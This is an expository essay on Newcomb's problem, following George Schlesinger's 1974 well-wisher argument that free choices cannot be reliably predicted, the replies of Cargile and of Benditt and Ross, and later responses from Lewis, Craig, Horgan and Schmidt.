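# Schlesinger's reply to Cargile and to Benditt and Ross on whether free choices can be predicted

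## Newcomb's problem and Schlesinger's 1974 argument against the predictor

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain. A person can take either a closed box alone or the closed box and a visible $1,000. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Most of the writing since then has asked which choice is rational.

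George Schlesinger, a philosopher who wrote on time, religion and scientific evidence, argued that the story leads to a contradiction, which we can avoid by denying that anyone could reliably predict free choices. His paper, "The Unpredictability of Free Choices", appeared in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in September 1974 (pages 209 to 221), according to the list of his publications in the APJ's *George Schlesinger* (2014). Critics replied within two years.

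### The problem as Nozick posed it

Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, retells Nozick's version closely. The predictor has never made a wrong prediction about the chooser. It makes its forecast and either fills the closed box or leaves it empty before the chooser chooses. The predictor need not be supernatural. When Nozick returned to the puzzle in 1974, he suggested imagining it as a graduate student from another planet who is testing a theory of human psychology and measures people's brain states before forecasting what they will do.

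A chooser might decide by tossing a coin, which even a fine psychologist cannot predict. Nozick therefore added a rule that the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it expects the chooser to randomise. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, takes the rule as a way to discourage randomising. The rule also narrows the dispute with Schlesinger to whether deliberate choices, which people make for reasons, can be predicted.

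That leaves four possible outcomes:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes only the closed box (one-boxing) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser takes both boxes (two-boxing) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The case for one box

The expected-utility argument weighs each payoff by its probability given the act, and adds up the results. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever way people choose. Craig does the sums:

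- One-boxing: (0.9 × $1,000,000) + (0.1 × $0) = $900,000
- Two-boxing: (0.1 × $1,001,000) + (0.9 × $1,000) = $101,000

One-boxing comes out almost nine times better. The predictor does not have to be anywhere near that good, though. Let *p* be its accuracy. The two choices are worth the same when

*p* × 1,000,000 = (1 − *p*) × 1,001,000 + *p* × 1,000

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*, so 2,000,000*p* = 1,001,000 and *p* = 0.5005. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected value when the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. At 51%, the expected value is $510,000 for one-boxing and $491,000 for two-boxing. The calculation assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of chooser and that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, but small departures from either assumption would only shift the threshold.

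Nozick tried to make this argument as persuasive as he could. He imagined that everyone who had taken only the closed box had received $1,000,000, while the "shrewdies" who had taken both had received $1,000. A bystander could then sensibly bet, at high odds, that the next two-boxer would get only $1,000. If there were a delay before the payout, the two-boxer ought to offer that bet too.

### The case for two

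The dominance argument starts from the fact that the predictor has already made its prediction. The $1,000,000 is either in the closed box or not, and nothing the chooser does now will change that. If it is there, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Either way, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, however accurate the predictor is.

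Nozick added details here too. He made the box with the $1,000 transparent. (Later writers, including Schmidtz and Wright in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), make it transparent from the start.) He also gave the closed box a transparent side facing away from the chooser, so that a third person can see whether the money is there. The chooser knows that this onlooker hopes they will take both boxes. Would the chooser still leave behind $1,000 in plain view, against the wishes of a friend who can see everything?

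Nozick had considered and rejected an obvious reply, that dominance reasoning works only when the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the acts. This means that learning which act someone performs doesn't change the probability of any state. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the choice is strong evidence about what is in the box. Nozick rejected the reply because of an example. A man knows that his father was one of two men, one of whom had a hereditary disease that kills early and also gives those who inherit it a scholarly bent. The son must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he slightly prefers the academic life. In Craig's version of the example, school is worth −20 to him if he has the disease and 100 if he does not, while baseball is worth −25 if he has it and 95 if he does not.

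Choosing school is evidence of the scholarly bent, and so of the disease. If, for illustration, the disease is 90% likely given that he picks school and 10% likely given that he picks baseball, then school has an expected value of −8 and baseball one of 83. Maximizing expected utility, calculated this way, would mean playing baseball to avoid having inherited a disease. Nozick called the reasoning "perfectly wild", since no career choice can change who the man's father was. He concluded that an act must *influence* the state of the world, not just be evidence about it, for the connection between them to matter to the decision.

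On those grounds he leaned towards taking both boxes. But he thought that if the predictor works by looking into the future and seeing the choice, the puzzle disappears and one should take only the closed box.

### What the readers of *Scientific American* made of it

Martin Gardner introduced the puzzle to a wide audience in his *Scientific American* column of July 1973. Nozick read more than 650 pages of readers' letters, and his report filled the March 1974 column, which Gardner titled *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Many of the one-boxers had worked out the 0.5005 cut-off for themselves and saw no problem. Five readers proposed some form of cheating.

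Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In a 2020 survey cited in *Newcomb's problem*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

The remaining 17 readers refused the terms of the puzzle. Thirteen thought its conditions impossible or inconsistent. Some objected on grounds of physics. One physicist wrote that the predictor would have to know about every light signal due to reach the chooser's eyes, and could gather that information only by faster-than-light means. Others held that a decision that is almost certainly predictable is not a free choice, whereas the puzzle assumes that people really do choose. Nozick found it hard to turn this into a proper argument, because people's choices seem to be exactly what the predictor predicts.

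The last four readers argued that the predictor cannot exist, because assuming it exists leads to a logical contradiction. Schlesinger defended much the same conclusion in his paper six months later.

### The well-wisher

Schlesinger built his argument on Nozick's onlooker. Call this person the well-wisher: someone who can see into the closed box, is intelligent enough to work out what follows, and wants what is best for the chooser. Craig's account of the 1974 paper yields these steps:

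1. A well-wisher who sees the contents of the closed box would always advise the chooser to take both boxes.
2. A well-wisher is someone who invariably advises the chooser to do what is in the chooser's best interests.
3. So taking both boxes is in the chooser's best interests.
4. Suppose, however, that one-boxing is right. Then it is not in the chooser's best interests to follow the well-wisher's advice.
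5. In that case it is not in the chooser's best interests to do what is in the chooser's best interests, which is a contradiction.

The first step rests only on the payoff table. If the well-wisher sees $1,000,000 in the closed box, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the closed box yields $1,000,000. If the closed box is empty, the amounts are $1,000 and nothing. The advice is to take both boxes in either case, so the chooser knows it without hearing it, and Weber therefore calls it imaginary advice. The well-wisher also doesn't have to estimate how good the predictor is, because the predictor's record matters to the chooser only as a clue to what is in the closed box, which the well-wisher can see.

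This makes the argument harder to reject than the plain appeal to dominance. Someone who thinks dominance reasoning fails whenever acts and states are correlated can refuse to use it here. It is more awkward to say that a well-informed friend who wants only one's own good is giving bad advice, and that one knows this in advance. A one-boxer has to say either that the friend would advise something else or that following the best-informed advice is a mistake.

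The idea still appeals to some people who give up on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the causal version of the dominance principle and offer counterexamples to it. They still defend two-boxing, using a principle that ties rational choice to guidance and to getting the most actual value, which the well-wisher can see but the chooser can only guess at.

### From the contradiction to the predictor

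So far the argument counts against one-boxing. A two-boxer could accept all of it, still accept that the predictor exists, and expect to get $1,000. Schlesinger went further and took the contradiction as a reason to reject part of the story itself.

He set out this step in a book published three years after the paper. In *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, Schlesinger (1977) observes that, by a rule of logic, a story that leads to a contradiction was impossible from the beginning. This is a *reductio*, an argument that rejects an assumption because a contradiction follows from it. The rule does not identify which part of the story is impossible, so he looked for the weakest one. It is surely possible to place two boxes in front of a player, and the other directly observable parts of the story seem possible too. But people infer from past successes, rather than observe, that the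 predictor is "virtually infallible", and Schlesinger picked this claim as the "most likely candidate" for rejection. He concluded by denying that the "so called predictor has great powers of prediction".

By Weber's account, the 1974 paper already contained the core of this. Schlesinger argued there that no amount of inductive evidence could increase the chooser's confidence in the predictor. The claim makes more sense within a reductio than on its own, since the predictor in Nozick's story has a perfect track record. If a reliable predictor is impossible in the way that a round square is, evidence cannot raise the probability that one exists, and even a thousand correct forecasts in a row are a remarkable coincidence.

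Schlesinger recommends taking both boxes. Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem*, a short essay on determinism and freedom, gives his reason as the inherent unpredictability of voluntary choices, while Weber points to the well-wisher's advice. The two reasons fit together. If the predictor has no insight into the choice, the closed box has some fixed chance *q* of holding the $1,000,000 whatever the chooser does. One-boxing is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 plus $1,000. The expected-utility argument now favours two-boxing by $1,000, the same amount as the dominance argument, so there is no longer any reason to take only one box or to reject the well-wisher's advice.

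### Which choices, and how good a predictor?

Schlesinger's title uses the word "free", but the accounts by Craig, Weber and Creature and Creator do not report a definition. The word could mean at least two things here. A free choice might be one that no earlier state of the world determines, in which case it is unsurprising that a predictor who studies earlier states would fail. Or it might be a deliberate choice between two available options, whatever its causes.

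The well-wisher argument seems to require only this more modest sense. Its premises are about advice, interests and the contents of a box, not causes. If the argument works, it should work even for a chooser whose every decision has a complete physical explanation, which is a much more surprising result. This result also sets Schlesinger apart from those of Gardner's readers who thought predictability was inconsistent with free will.

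In his report on the letters, Nozick pointed out that a predictable decision need not be a caused one, since a being that could see into the future might foresee an uncaused decision. Events could also follow fixed laws and still be unpredictable, if no procedure could compute those laws. So denying that free choices are predictable does not commit anyone to the view that they are uncaused.

Schlesinger did connect the puzzle with free will. According to Weber, he pointed out that one-boxing might be interpreted as backward causation, as if a choice made today had put money in a box yesterday, and he saw this as a challenge to the possibility of free will. Weber also reports that Schlesinger considered free will *inherently* unpredictable, which suggests that more data or better brain scans would not help to predict free choices.

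Descriptions vary on how much prediction Schlesinger meant to rule out. Craig, writing on divine foreknowledge and citing Schlesinger's later book *Aspects of Time* (1980), reports him as concluding that an infallible and omniscient predictor cannot exist. That narrow conclusion would barely affect Nozick's story, since its predictor only has to be *almost* certainly right. The 1977 chapter goes further and denies "great powers" of prediction. Weber finds a still broader claim in the 1974 paper, that no track record should raise anyone's confidence.

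The logic of the argument favours a broad reading, since no step refers to the predictor's accuracy. The contradiction arises whenever one-boxing is the right choice, which, by the expected-utility argument, it is at any accuracy above 50.05%. Taken literally, the reductio therefore rules out a predictor who is right 51% of the time as well as one who is never wrong.

It is less clear how far the argument applies beyond Newcomb's boxes. People regularly forecast one another's deliberate choices, such as which candidate a neighbour will vote for or whether a friend will accept a job, and they are often right. These forecasts lead to no contradiction, because nobody has filled a box based on them. The well-wisher argument depends on payoffs that someone has tied to a prediction, so it directly concerns choices with such payoffs. Schlesinger's 1974 title claimed unpredictability for "free choices"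 without qualification, while his 1977 title limited the claim to "some human choices".

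## The objections of Cargile and of Benditt and Ross, and Schlesinger's 1976 reply

Two sets of critics answered Schlesinger in the journal that had published him, the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. James Cargile's *Newcomb's Paradox* appeared in 1975 (vol. 26, pp. 234–239). T. M. Benditt and D. J. Ross followed in 1976 with a note that Weber lists under the same title (vol. 27, pp. 161–164). Schlesinger's *Unpredictability: A Reply to Cargile and to Benditt and Ross* came out that September (vol. 27, pp. 267–274), according to the APJ's list.

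Later writers quote or paraphrase Cargile on several points, but they describe Benditt and Ross's argument in only two words and say very little about Schlesinger's reply.

### Cargile on dominance

Craig lists Cargile among those who hold that dominance reasoning is valid only when the states of the world are causally and probabilistically independent of the acts. On this view, the dominance argument does not apply to Newcomb's problem, because the choice is evidence about what is in the closed box. Craig also lists Doris Olin, as well as Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit, who had argued for one-boxing in the same journal in 1972.

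Nozick had already rejected this view because of his example of the son choosing a career. He added that the order of events is not crucial. The predictor could make its forecast, wait for the person to choose, and only then put money in the box according to the forecast. The contents would be unsettled when the person chose, but the choice would not affect them. Cargile's requirement therefore defeats the dominance argument only if correlation without influence is enough to do so, which is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.

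The requirement weakens Schlesinger's argument less, because his well-wisher looks into the closed box. Once the well-wisher has looked, the probability that the box contains $1,000,000 is either 1 or 0, whatever the chooser does. Given what the well-wisher knows, states and acts are therefore independent, so the well-wisher can use dominance reasoning even under Cargile's requirement.

The chooser cannot see the contents, and hearing the advice does not help, because a friend who would recommend two-boxing whatever they are reveals nothing about them. A one-boxer could therefore say that the well-wisher and the chooser both reason correctly but from different evidence, and that Schlesinger's phrase "best interests" obscures this difference. Neither Craig nor Weber reports whether Cargile went on to argue this.

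Weber does attribute a related point to him. Cargile, Isaac Levi and Ellery Eells all argued, in Weber's summary, that the probability of a correct prediction must depend on what the agent chooses. The usual calculation uses one accuracy figure for everyone. Suppose instead that the predictor's accuracy is *a* for one-boxers and *b* for two-boxers. One-boxing is then worth *a* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth (1 − *b*) × $1,001,000 + *b* × $1,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value only if

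*a* + *b* > 1.001

A good overall record does not guarantee this. Imagine that 90% of people one-box and that a predictor always fills the closed box. The predictor is right 90% of the time, but *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Nozick's story excludes this predictor, because all the earlier two-boxers found the closed box empty.

A predictor with no insight into people's choices fills the closed box equally often for both kinds of chooser, so *a* + *b* = 1. Such a predictor can still have a high success rate if most people choose alike. Schlesinger had to deny that the sum could exceed 1 except by luck.

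### Free, and still "seen"

Cargile also wrote that the player is free but "just cannot escape being 'seen' making his free choice", a sentence Craig quotes with approval. This is an objection to the inference that if someone can foresee a choice, the choice is not free.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit accepted the inference, holding that the facts of the story imply that there is no free choice, although people still have the illusion of it and must behave as if they had it. Don Locke argued in 1978 that once the predictor has made one prediction, it is too late for it to have made the other. If the predictor is absolutely infallible, the chooser is then equally unable to do anything except what it predicted. Schlesinger, as Craig reads him, argued from the existence of free choice to the conclusion that an infallible predictor cannot exist. Cargile's remark allows for both the predictor and free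 choice.

Ordinary observation supports his view, since someone who watches a friend order coffee knows what the friend chose without making the choice any less free. Nozick compared a predictor that looks into the future to a bystander who is in the room and sees which box the person opens. If watching a choice as it happens leaves it free, watching it in advance may also leave it free.

Defiance does not prevent a choice from being predicted either. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov said he would take both boxes as a gesture in favour of free will, even though God would almost certainly have foreseen the gesture and left the closed box empty.

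Craig defends the same position for the case where the predictor is God. If a person one-boxes on Tuesday, it was already true on Monday that they would. Tuesday's choice makes Monday's statement true, but it does not cause anything on Monday. Craig calls the relation between a true statement and the fact it describes semantic, not causal. God knows every truth, so God knows this one, and would have known a different one if the person had been going to choose differently. It follows that the person *will* not take both boxes, but not that they *could* not.

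This defence relies on the predictor being omniscient. Nozick's graduate student from another planet can learn truths about Tuesday only from evidence available on Monday, such as brain states, which are useful only so far as they lead to the choice. In that case "seen" means "calculated". Whether the chooser is free then depends on whether a choice can be free if earlier events bring it about, an older question that the remark Craig quotes does not answer.

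Dennis Ahern raised a difficulty that applies even to a predictor that sees the future. Someone who takes only the closed box and finds $1,000,000 in it must maintain that taking both boxes would not have brought them $1,001,000, even though the boxes together held that sum. An opponent will reply that it would have, since the money was there, and that if they insist otherwise, they cannot have been free to take both. Craig, who likens this reply to Schlesinger's, concedes that "a feeling of strangeness remains" but denies that there is a contradiction.

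The difficulty largely disappears if the predictor is very good but not perfect. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, one two-boxer in ten leaves with $1,001,000, so a one-boxer who found the million could have had the extra $1,000 as well. Locke's argument from impossibility no longer applies either. His milder suggestion, that any freedom the chooser has to defy the prediction is "a freedom I am unlikely to exercise", still applies, but Cargile could accept it, since people are free to pour their morning coffee down the sink even though anyone can predict that most of them won't.

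Weber offers a model in which choices are both deliberate and perfectly predictable. He treats Newcomb's problem as a game and gives the predictor some chance of literally seeing the choice:

1. The predictor puts either $1,000,000 or nothing in the closed box.
2. The chooser, who cannot see what it did, takes one box or both.
3. With probability *s*, in the chooser's estimation, the predictor sees the choice and can still change the contents to match it.

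If the predictor does not get this second chance, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. If it does, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 from the closed box, while two-boxing leaves that box empty. For someone who values each dollar equally, one-boxing is therefore better when *s* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, or when *s* is above 0.1%. The predictor knows the chooser's estimate and can make the same calculation, so it always decides correctly at the first step whether to fill the box.

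The predictor in this model only has to work out what a person with certain beliefs and aims has most reason to do, so it needs no brain scans or track record. Weber has to alter the story by adding the chance of a late change and assuming that the predictor knows the chooser's beliefs. The model is still awkward for anyone who thinks that free choices are inherently unpredictable, as Weber says Schlesinger did, because people who act on good reasons are often easier to predict than people who act on a whim.

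Cargile's point about freedom is weaker against the well-wisher argument, because no step in that argument depends on the claim that a predictable choice is unfree. Schlesinger could have accepted the whole point and still claimed to have found a contradiction.

### An "incredible" story

Cargile called the game "incredible" (p. 238). Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, quotes the word alongside J. L. Mackie's verdict that the game "simply cannot occur". Schmidt attributes both reactions to the lack of any physically plausible account of how someone could play it.

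Cargile says that the player cannot escape being seen, and also that the story is not believable. These claims are consistent if the first means that the player would still be free if there were such a predictor. Cargile would then doubt the predictor because the story is incredible, and Schlesinger because it is contradictory. Enough evidence might make an incredible but possible story believable, whereas no evidence can support a contradiction. This is only one way to reconcile the two remarks, since we cannot tell from a single quoted word which part of the story Cargile found hard to believe.

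Schmidt set out to make the game believable. In his story, people wake up on their birthdays to find two open boxes on the kitchen table. One contains a cheque for £1,000. The other looks empty but holds a cheque too small for any human instrument to detect, made out for either £1,000,000 or nothing. The senders are "dwarfs", many orders of magnitude smaller than the particles that make up human bodies. They can measure those particles precisely enough to calculate what a person will do up to 24 hours ahead, much as astronomers calculate the motion of planets. They write the tiny cheque nearly a day before the player reads the rules. Thousands of people play, and the banks pay out exactly as the dwarfs promised.

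Schmidt also addresses the problem that the dwarfs might spoil their own forecasts by delivering boxes and letters. The dwarfs act on the human world by nudging atoms, and the nudges take more than 24 hours to have any noticeable effect, so nothing they do can change what the player does within the period of a forecast.

The story involves no time travel or signals from the future, but it requires a deterministic universe that obeys classical physics. Our universe is not like that, so the story gives no reason to expect such a predictor here. It is a bigger problem for Schlesinger than for Cargile, because a consistent story about a reliable predictor is a counterexample to the claim that any such story is contradictory. Schlesinger might respond that nobody in a deterministic universe chooses freely. But the well-wisher argument has no premise about causes, so if it is sound, the dwarfs'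 game should also contain a contradiction.

The laboratory evidence that Weber cites falls far short of the dwarfs' ability to forecast a considered choice about a million dollars. Benjamin Libet and colleagues found in 1983 that unconscious brain activity precedes a simple voluntary act by only 150 to 800 milliseconds. Weber also cites C. Langan's objection that such acts were probably small parts of a larger task that the participants had already consciously decided to do.

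### Benditt and Ross, and the reply

Weber calls Benditt and Ross's counterargument "largely intuitive", in a sentence that also covers Locke and a 1981 paper by Terence Horgan. That sentence directly follows his summary of how Schlesinger used the well-wisher's advice to defend two-boxing, which suggests that Benditt and Ross were attacking that defence, but Weber does not identify the premise they rejected. He mentions Cargile's point about probabilities elsewhere in the survey, so Cargile seems to have had a different target.

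Craig also does not report which choice they recommended, and the writers he groups them with do not settle the question. Horgan defended one-boxing, but Craig places Locke with the philosopher David Lewis, a committed two-boxer. Lewis answered the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" by saying that the riches in Newcomb's problem are reserved for the irrational. A critic who rejected Schlesinger's argument for taking both boxes might well have favored taking both for another reason.

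Schlesinger's eight-page reply was longer than either of the papers it answered. Weber's bibliography includes the other three papers in the exchange but not this one. Craig cites Schlesinger's 1980 book for Schlesinger's view of the predictor. Neither Weber nor Craig says how Schlesinger dealt with each objection in the reply, what he conceded, or whether he gave any new argument or example.

Whatever Schlesinger conceded, he kept his main conclusion and still rejected the predictor in the 1977 chapter because of the contradiction. He also announced a further argument that no evidence could ever establish the predictor's skill. That position is much stronger than finding the story incredible. It implies that Nozick's bystander has no good reason to bet against the next two-boxer, however many earlier players the bystander has watched.

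## How Schlesinger extended the argument, and the answers it received

Schlesinger returned to the predictor several times in the four years after his reply. The APJ's list places two papers in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, "Perfect Diagnosticians and Incompetent Predictors" in December 1976 and a three-page note, "You Can Always Depend on the Perfect Judge", in May 1977. He also discussed Newcomb's problem in two books, *Religion and Scientific Method* (1977) and *Aspects of Time* (1980). The books add the claims that no evidence could show the predictor to be skilled and that the predictor itself would have to admit that the chooser loses nothing by taking both boxes.

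### Evidence for a predictor

Schlesinger (1977) discusses Newcomb's problem in a book about religion. In *Newcomb's Problem of Choice*, the first of its chapters on the subject, he presents the problem as a detour he needs in order to discuss how evidence might confirm the theistic hypothesis. He gives the reductio in the next chapter and promises the argument about evidence for the chapter after that. Schlesinger writes that no evidence could establish the predictor's proficiency "qua predictor", that is, in its role as a predictor.

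That phrase allows that the being is good at something else. A doctor who diagnoses measles identifies a condition the patient already has, while a predictor forecasts something that has not happened yet. Schlesinger's 1976 title draws the same contrast, so he may have thought that a being with a long run of successes was only reading the chooser's present state. However, a title and a phrase are weak evidence for this interpretation, and they do not supply an argument.

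The claim about evidence could strengthen the reductio by justifying Schlesinger's decision to reject the assumption that the predictor is skilled, rather than some other part of the story. But the claim adds nothing unless he has a reason for it that is independent of the reductio.

A simple calculation shows how strong the claim is. Suppose an observer thinks there is one chance in a billion that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that otherwise it is guessing, with an even chance of being right. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds of skill by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. After 31 correct forecasts in a row, skill is more likely than guessing. An observer who starts at one in a trillion needs 41. The observer might instead suspect a trick, such as a trapdoor under the closed box, but further checks could rule that out. Only an observer who starts at exactly zero could see endless correct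 forecasts and remain unconvinced, and zero is hard to justify unless such skill is impossible.

thiagovscoelho (2025), in *against newcomb*, a blog essay, makes a related claim about the chooser. Anyone who believes they are in a true Newcomb situation has fallen for an illusion or reasoned badly, and should revise their beliefs until they no longer think so. This is a claim about what people should believe, so it does not require the predictor to be impossible.

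Schlesinger may not have narrowed his 1974 claim about "free choices" when he put "some" in the title of the reductio chapter. The word could refer only to choices whose payoffs depend on a forecast, but it could equally refer to all free choices, as distinct from habits and reflexes. He certainly didn't narrow his claim about evidence, which allowed no exceptions.

### What the predictor would have to admit

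Craig reports Schlesinger's second addition, from *Aspects of Time*. The predictor has sealed the closed box and knows its contents. Someone asks whether the chooser would lose anything by trying to take both boxes. Schlesinger argued that the predictor has to say no, because the contents will stay the same. It may believe that taking both "is not open" to the chooser, but it can still truthfully say that the chooser would be better off doing so.

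This addition blocks one reply to the original argument. A one-boxer could object that the well-wisher sees the money but doesn't know why it is there or what the chooser is about to do. The predictor knows both and, according to Schlesinger, gives the same verdict. The phrase "not open" raises a problem, however, because if the chooser really cannot take both boxes, the verdict that taking both would be better may be true but cannot serve as advice.

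Craig cites R. E. Grandy's *What the Well-Wisher Didn't Know* (1977) and David Lewis for the point that it doesn't matter whether the prediction comes before the choice. Lewis thought it was "agreed all around" that what matters is whether the prediction is causally independent of the choice. His example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects separately decide whether to betray each other. Lewis counted it as a Newcomb problem even though neither suspect has to decide first.

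If timing is irrelevant, Schlesinger's argument has a gap. In Nozick's variation, the money goes into the box only after the choice, so a well-wisher would have nothing to see at the time of choosing. Yet the rational choice should be the same as in the original game, so what the well-wisher sees cannot fully explain why that choice is rational.

Schlesinger's "Perfect Judge" note may have answered Grandy, whose paper appeared earlier in the journal's 1977 volume (pages 82 to 90; the note is on pages 136 to 138). But unlike the title of Schlesinger's 1976 reply, the note's title names no opponent, and neither Craig nor the APJ's list connects the note to Grandy's paper. The "perfect judge" could equally be a successor to the "perfect diagnosticians" of five months earlier.

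### Keeping the predictor and taking both boxes

Schlesinger's contradiction depends on three assumptions: that the predictor has some skill, that such skill makes one-boxing the right choice, and that the well-wisher's advice serves the chooser's best interests. Rejecting any one of them removes the contradiction. Schlesinger looked for the weak point only in the story, but the expected-utility argument is a theory of how to choose, not part of the story, and a two-boxer can reject it.

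Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed an alternative in 1978. In their example, as Craig retells it, King Solomon is considering adultery. He learns that charismatic kings rarely face revolts, that charisma is purely genetic, and that refraining from adultery would be a sign of it. Solomon would welcome the news that he was about to refrain, but refraining would not make him charismatic. Gibbard and Harper concluded that the usual calculation measures how welcome the news of an act would be, when it should measure the act's expected effects.

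In Newcomb's problem, neither act can change the contents of the closed box, so a causal calculation assigns the same probability to the million being there whichever act the chooser is considering. The expected payoff of two-boxing is therefore $1,000 higher, whether the predictor has no insight or is right every time.

Lewis defends this view in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He accepts that one-boxers will get their millions and two-boxers their thousands, but says two-boxers never had any choice about the million because it wasn't there when they chose. He also concedes that one-boxers can consistently reject this explanation, and calls the dispute a standoff.

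Others defended two-boxing during Schlesinger's exchange with his critics. *A Solution to the Predictor Paradox* (1976) lists Schlesinger's 1974 paper as a different solution and recommends taking both boxes, since the thousand is there to be taken. A footnote replaces the million with a certificate of eternal happiness and makes the alternative eternal damnation. The author still thinks it rational to take both boxes, but wonders whether anyone "would have the courage to be rational".

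Lewis also describes a predictor story that really is impossible. The predictor is as skilled as before, but it now promises to leave the million only for people it expects to choose *irrationally* by the one-boxer's standard. By that standard, one-boxing is rational when

P(million | one box) > P(million | both boxes) + 0.001

where 0.001 is the visible $1,000 as a fraction of the million. Lewis checks every case:

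- If one-boxing is rational, the million goes to two-boxers. The first probability is then close to 0 and the second close to 1, so one-boxing is irrational after all.
- If two-boxing is rational, the million goes to one-boxers. The probabilities are then close to 1 and 0, so two-boxing is irrational after all.
- If the choices are tied, neither is irrational and nobody gets the million. Both probabilities are then close to 0 and two-boxing is better by $1,000, so the choices are not tied.

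The story contradicts itself because it includes a promise that nobody could keep, so the contradiction is no reason to doubt the predictor's skill. Lewis says that Newcomb's problem, unlike this one, is possible. His example undermines Schlesinger's inference from a contradiction in the story to a limit on prediction.

### Letting the past vary

Craig also keeps the predictor, but he recommends one box, so he has to reject the well-wisher's advice.

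His answer depends on what a one-boxer who found $1,000,000 would have got by taking both boxes, which is also the question behind Ahern's difficulty. To answer it, we imagine them taking both boxes in a situation otherwise as similar as possible to the real one. Lewis's standard method keeps the past as it was, so the million is still there and they get $1,001,000. Terence Horgan argued that in Newcomb's problem we should keep the predictor's accuracy instead. The predictor then foresaw the different choice and left out the million, so they get $1,000. Horgan's answer is a backtracking counterfactual, a statement that if someone now acted differently, the past would have been different. He defended it on practical grounds, arguing that choosers are almost certain that the predictor is right, so they can ignore situations in which it is wrong.

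Craig applies this to both the well-wisher and the predictor. A well-wisher who sees the million should rejoice that their friend is about to take one box, while one who sees an empty box should regret that the friend is about to blunder by taking both. Either way, hoping for a particular choice is pointless, because the contents of the box already show what it will be. If someone asks the predictor whether the chooser would lose by taking both boxes, it should say yes, because in that case it would not have put the million there.

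This answer works best when the predictor is God, the case that interests Craig most. If the predictor is right only 90% of the time, a well-wisher who looks in the box learns much less about what their friend will do. Suppose half of all people one-box. A well-wisher who sees the million should then think it 90% likely that their friend will take one box. That leaves a 10% chance that the friend will take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000, which the well-wisher could reasonably hope for.

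Craig then imagines that the chooser can see the contents too. He thinks someone who had resolved to take one box would not change their mind, because they would know that if they took both, the million would turn out to be a hallucination or somehow unreal, though this would be hard to believe while looking at the money.

Two-boxers such as Lewis reply that backtracking is out of place here, however accurate the predictor, because the contents do not causally depend on the choice. Ellery Eells accused Horgan of assuming backtracking in order to defend it. Eells proposed that when we imagine a different act, we should change only what that act would cause. One-boxing would then make sense only if causes could work backwards. Craig replies that this rule begs the question, since the past might depend on a choice in some non-causal way. Horgan eventually called the debate a "hopeless stalemate".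 Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much, and points to Horgan's own variation in which two-boxing leads to the chooser's death. But Lewis could say that this predictor merely punishes rational people more severely.

Craig also endorses a payoff table from John Ferejohn, whose columns show whether the predictor is right instead of what it predicted:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
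| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither choice is better in both columns, so the dominance argument does not apply, and one-boxing is the better choice if the predictor is probably right. The weakness of this table is that the choice affects which column applies. If the million is already in the box, taking one box makes the forecast right and taking both makes it wrong. A two-boxer will insist on columns that the choice cannot affect, like those in the original table.

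Craig treats a God who *cannot* err as a separate case. In that case, no one could possibly take both boxes and find the million, so one-boxing is the better choice without any special appeal to backtracking. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to think infallibility makes a difference, and attributes the belief that it does to a well-documented cognitive illusion. But the paper counts a predictor as infallible if it is certainly right in the actual case, which is weaker than being unable to err in any possible case.

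Foreknowledge may be harder for two-boxers than Newcomb's original predictor. Lewis himself called decisions made with foreknowledge "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". *Decision and foreknowledge* quotes him and argues that a version of causal decision theory can handle such decisions. In its cases, the choosers themselves have knowledge caused by future events, so they are more like Craig's chooser who sees the money than like players of the ordinary game.

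### The dwarfs' reply to Schlesinger

Schmidt imagines dwarfs who calculate people's behaviour a day ahead in a deterministic universe, and these dwarfs answer Schlesinger's argument directly. A philosopher writes to ask why he shouldn't follow the advice of an imaginary observer who can see the tiny cheque and would tell him to take everything, an argument Schmidt credits to Schlesinger's 1974 paper.

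If the player asks before the dwarfs make their forecast, the dwarfs recommend leaving the £1,000. They say advice is futile after that. They also can't reveal the amount in time, because their nudges act too slowly to produce a readable message before the player's deadline. They know of no being like the observer.

They concede that a player who learned the amount in time would "of course" take both cheques, whereas Craig's clear-sighted chooser would not. The delay also keeps the story consistent, because a player who knew the forecast could deliberately falsify it.

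The reply does not fully answer the argument from the well-wisher, because the player can work out the well-wisher's advice without hearing it. The argument depends on whether the player would have received more by taking both boxes, a counterfactual question on which Craig and Lewis disagree. Schmidt sets this question aside because people's intuitions differ.

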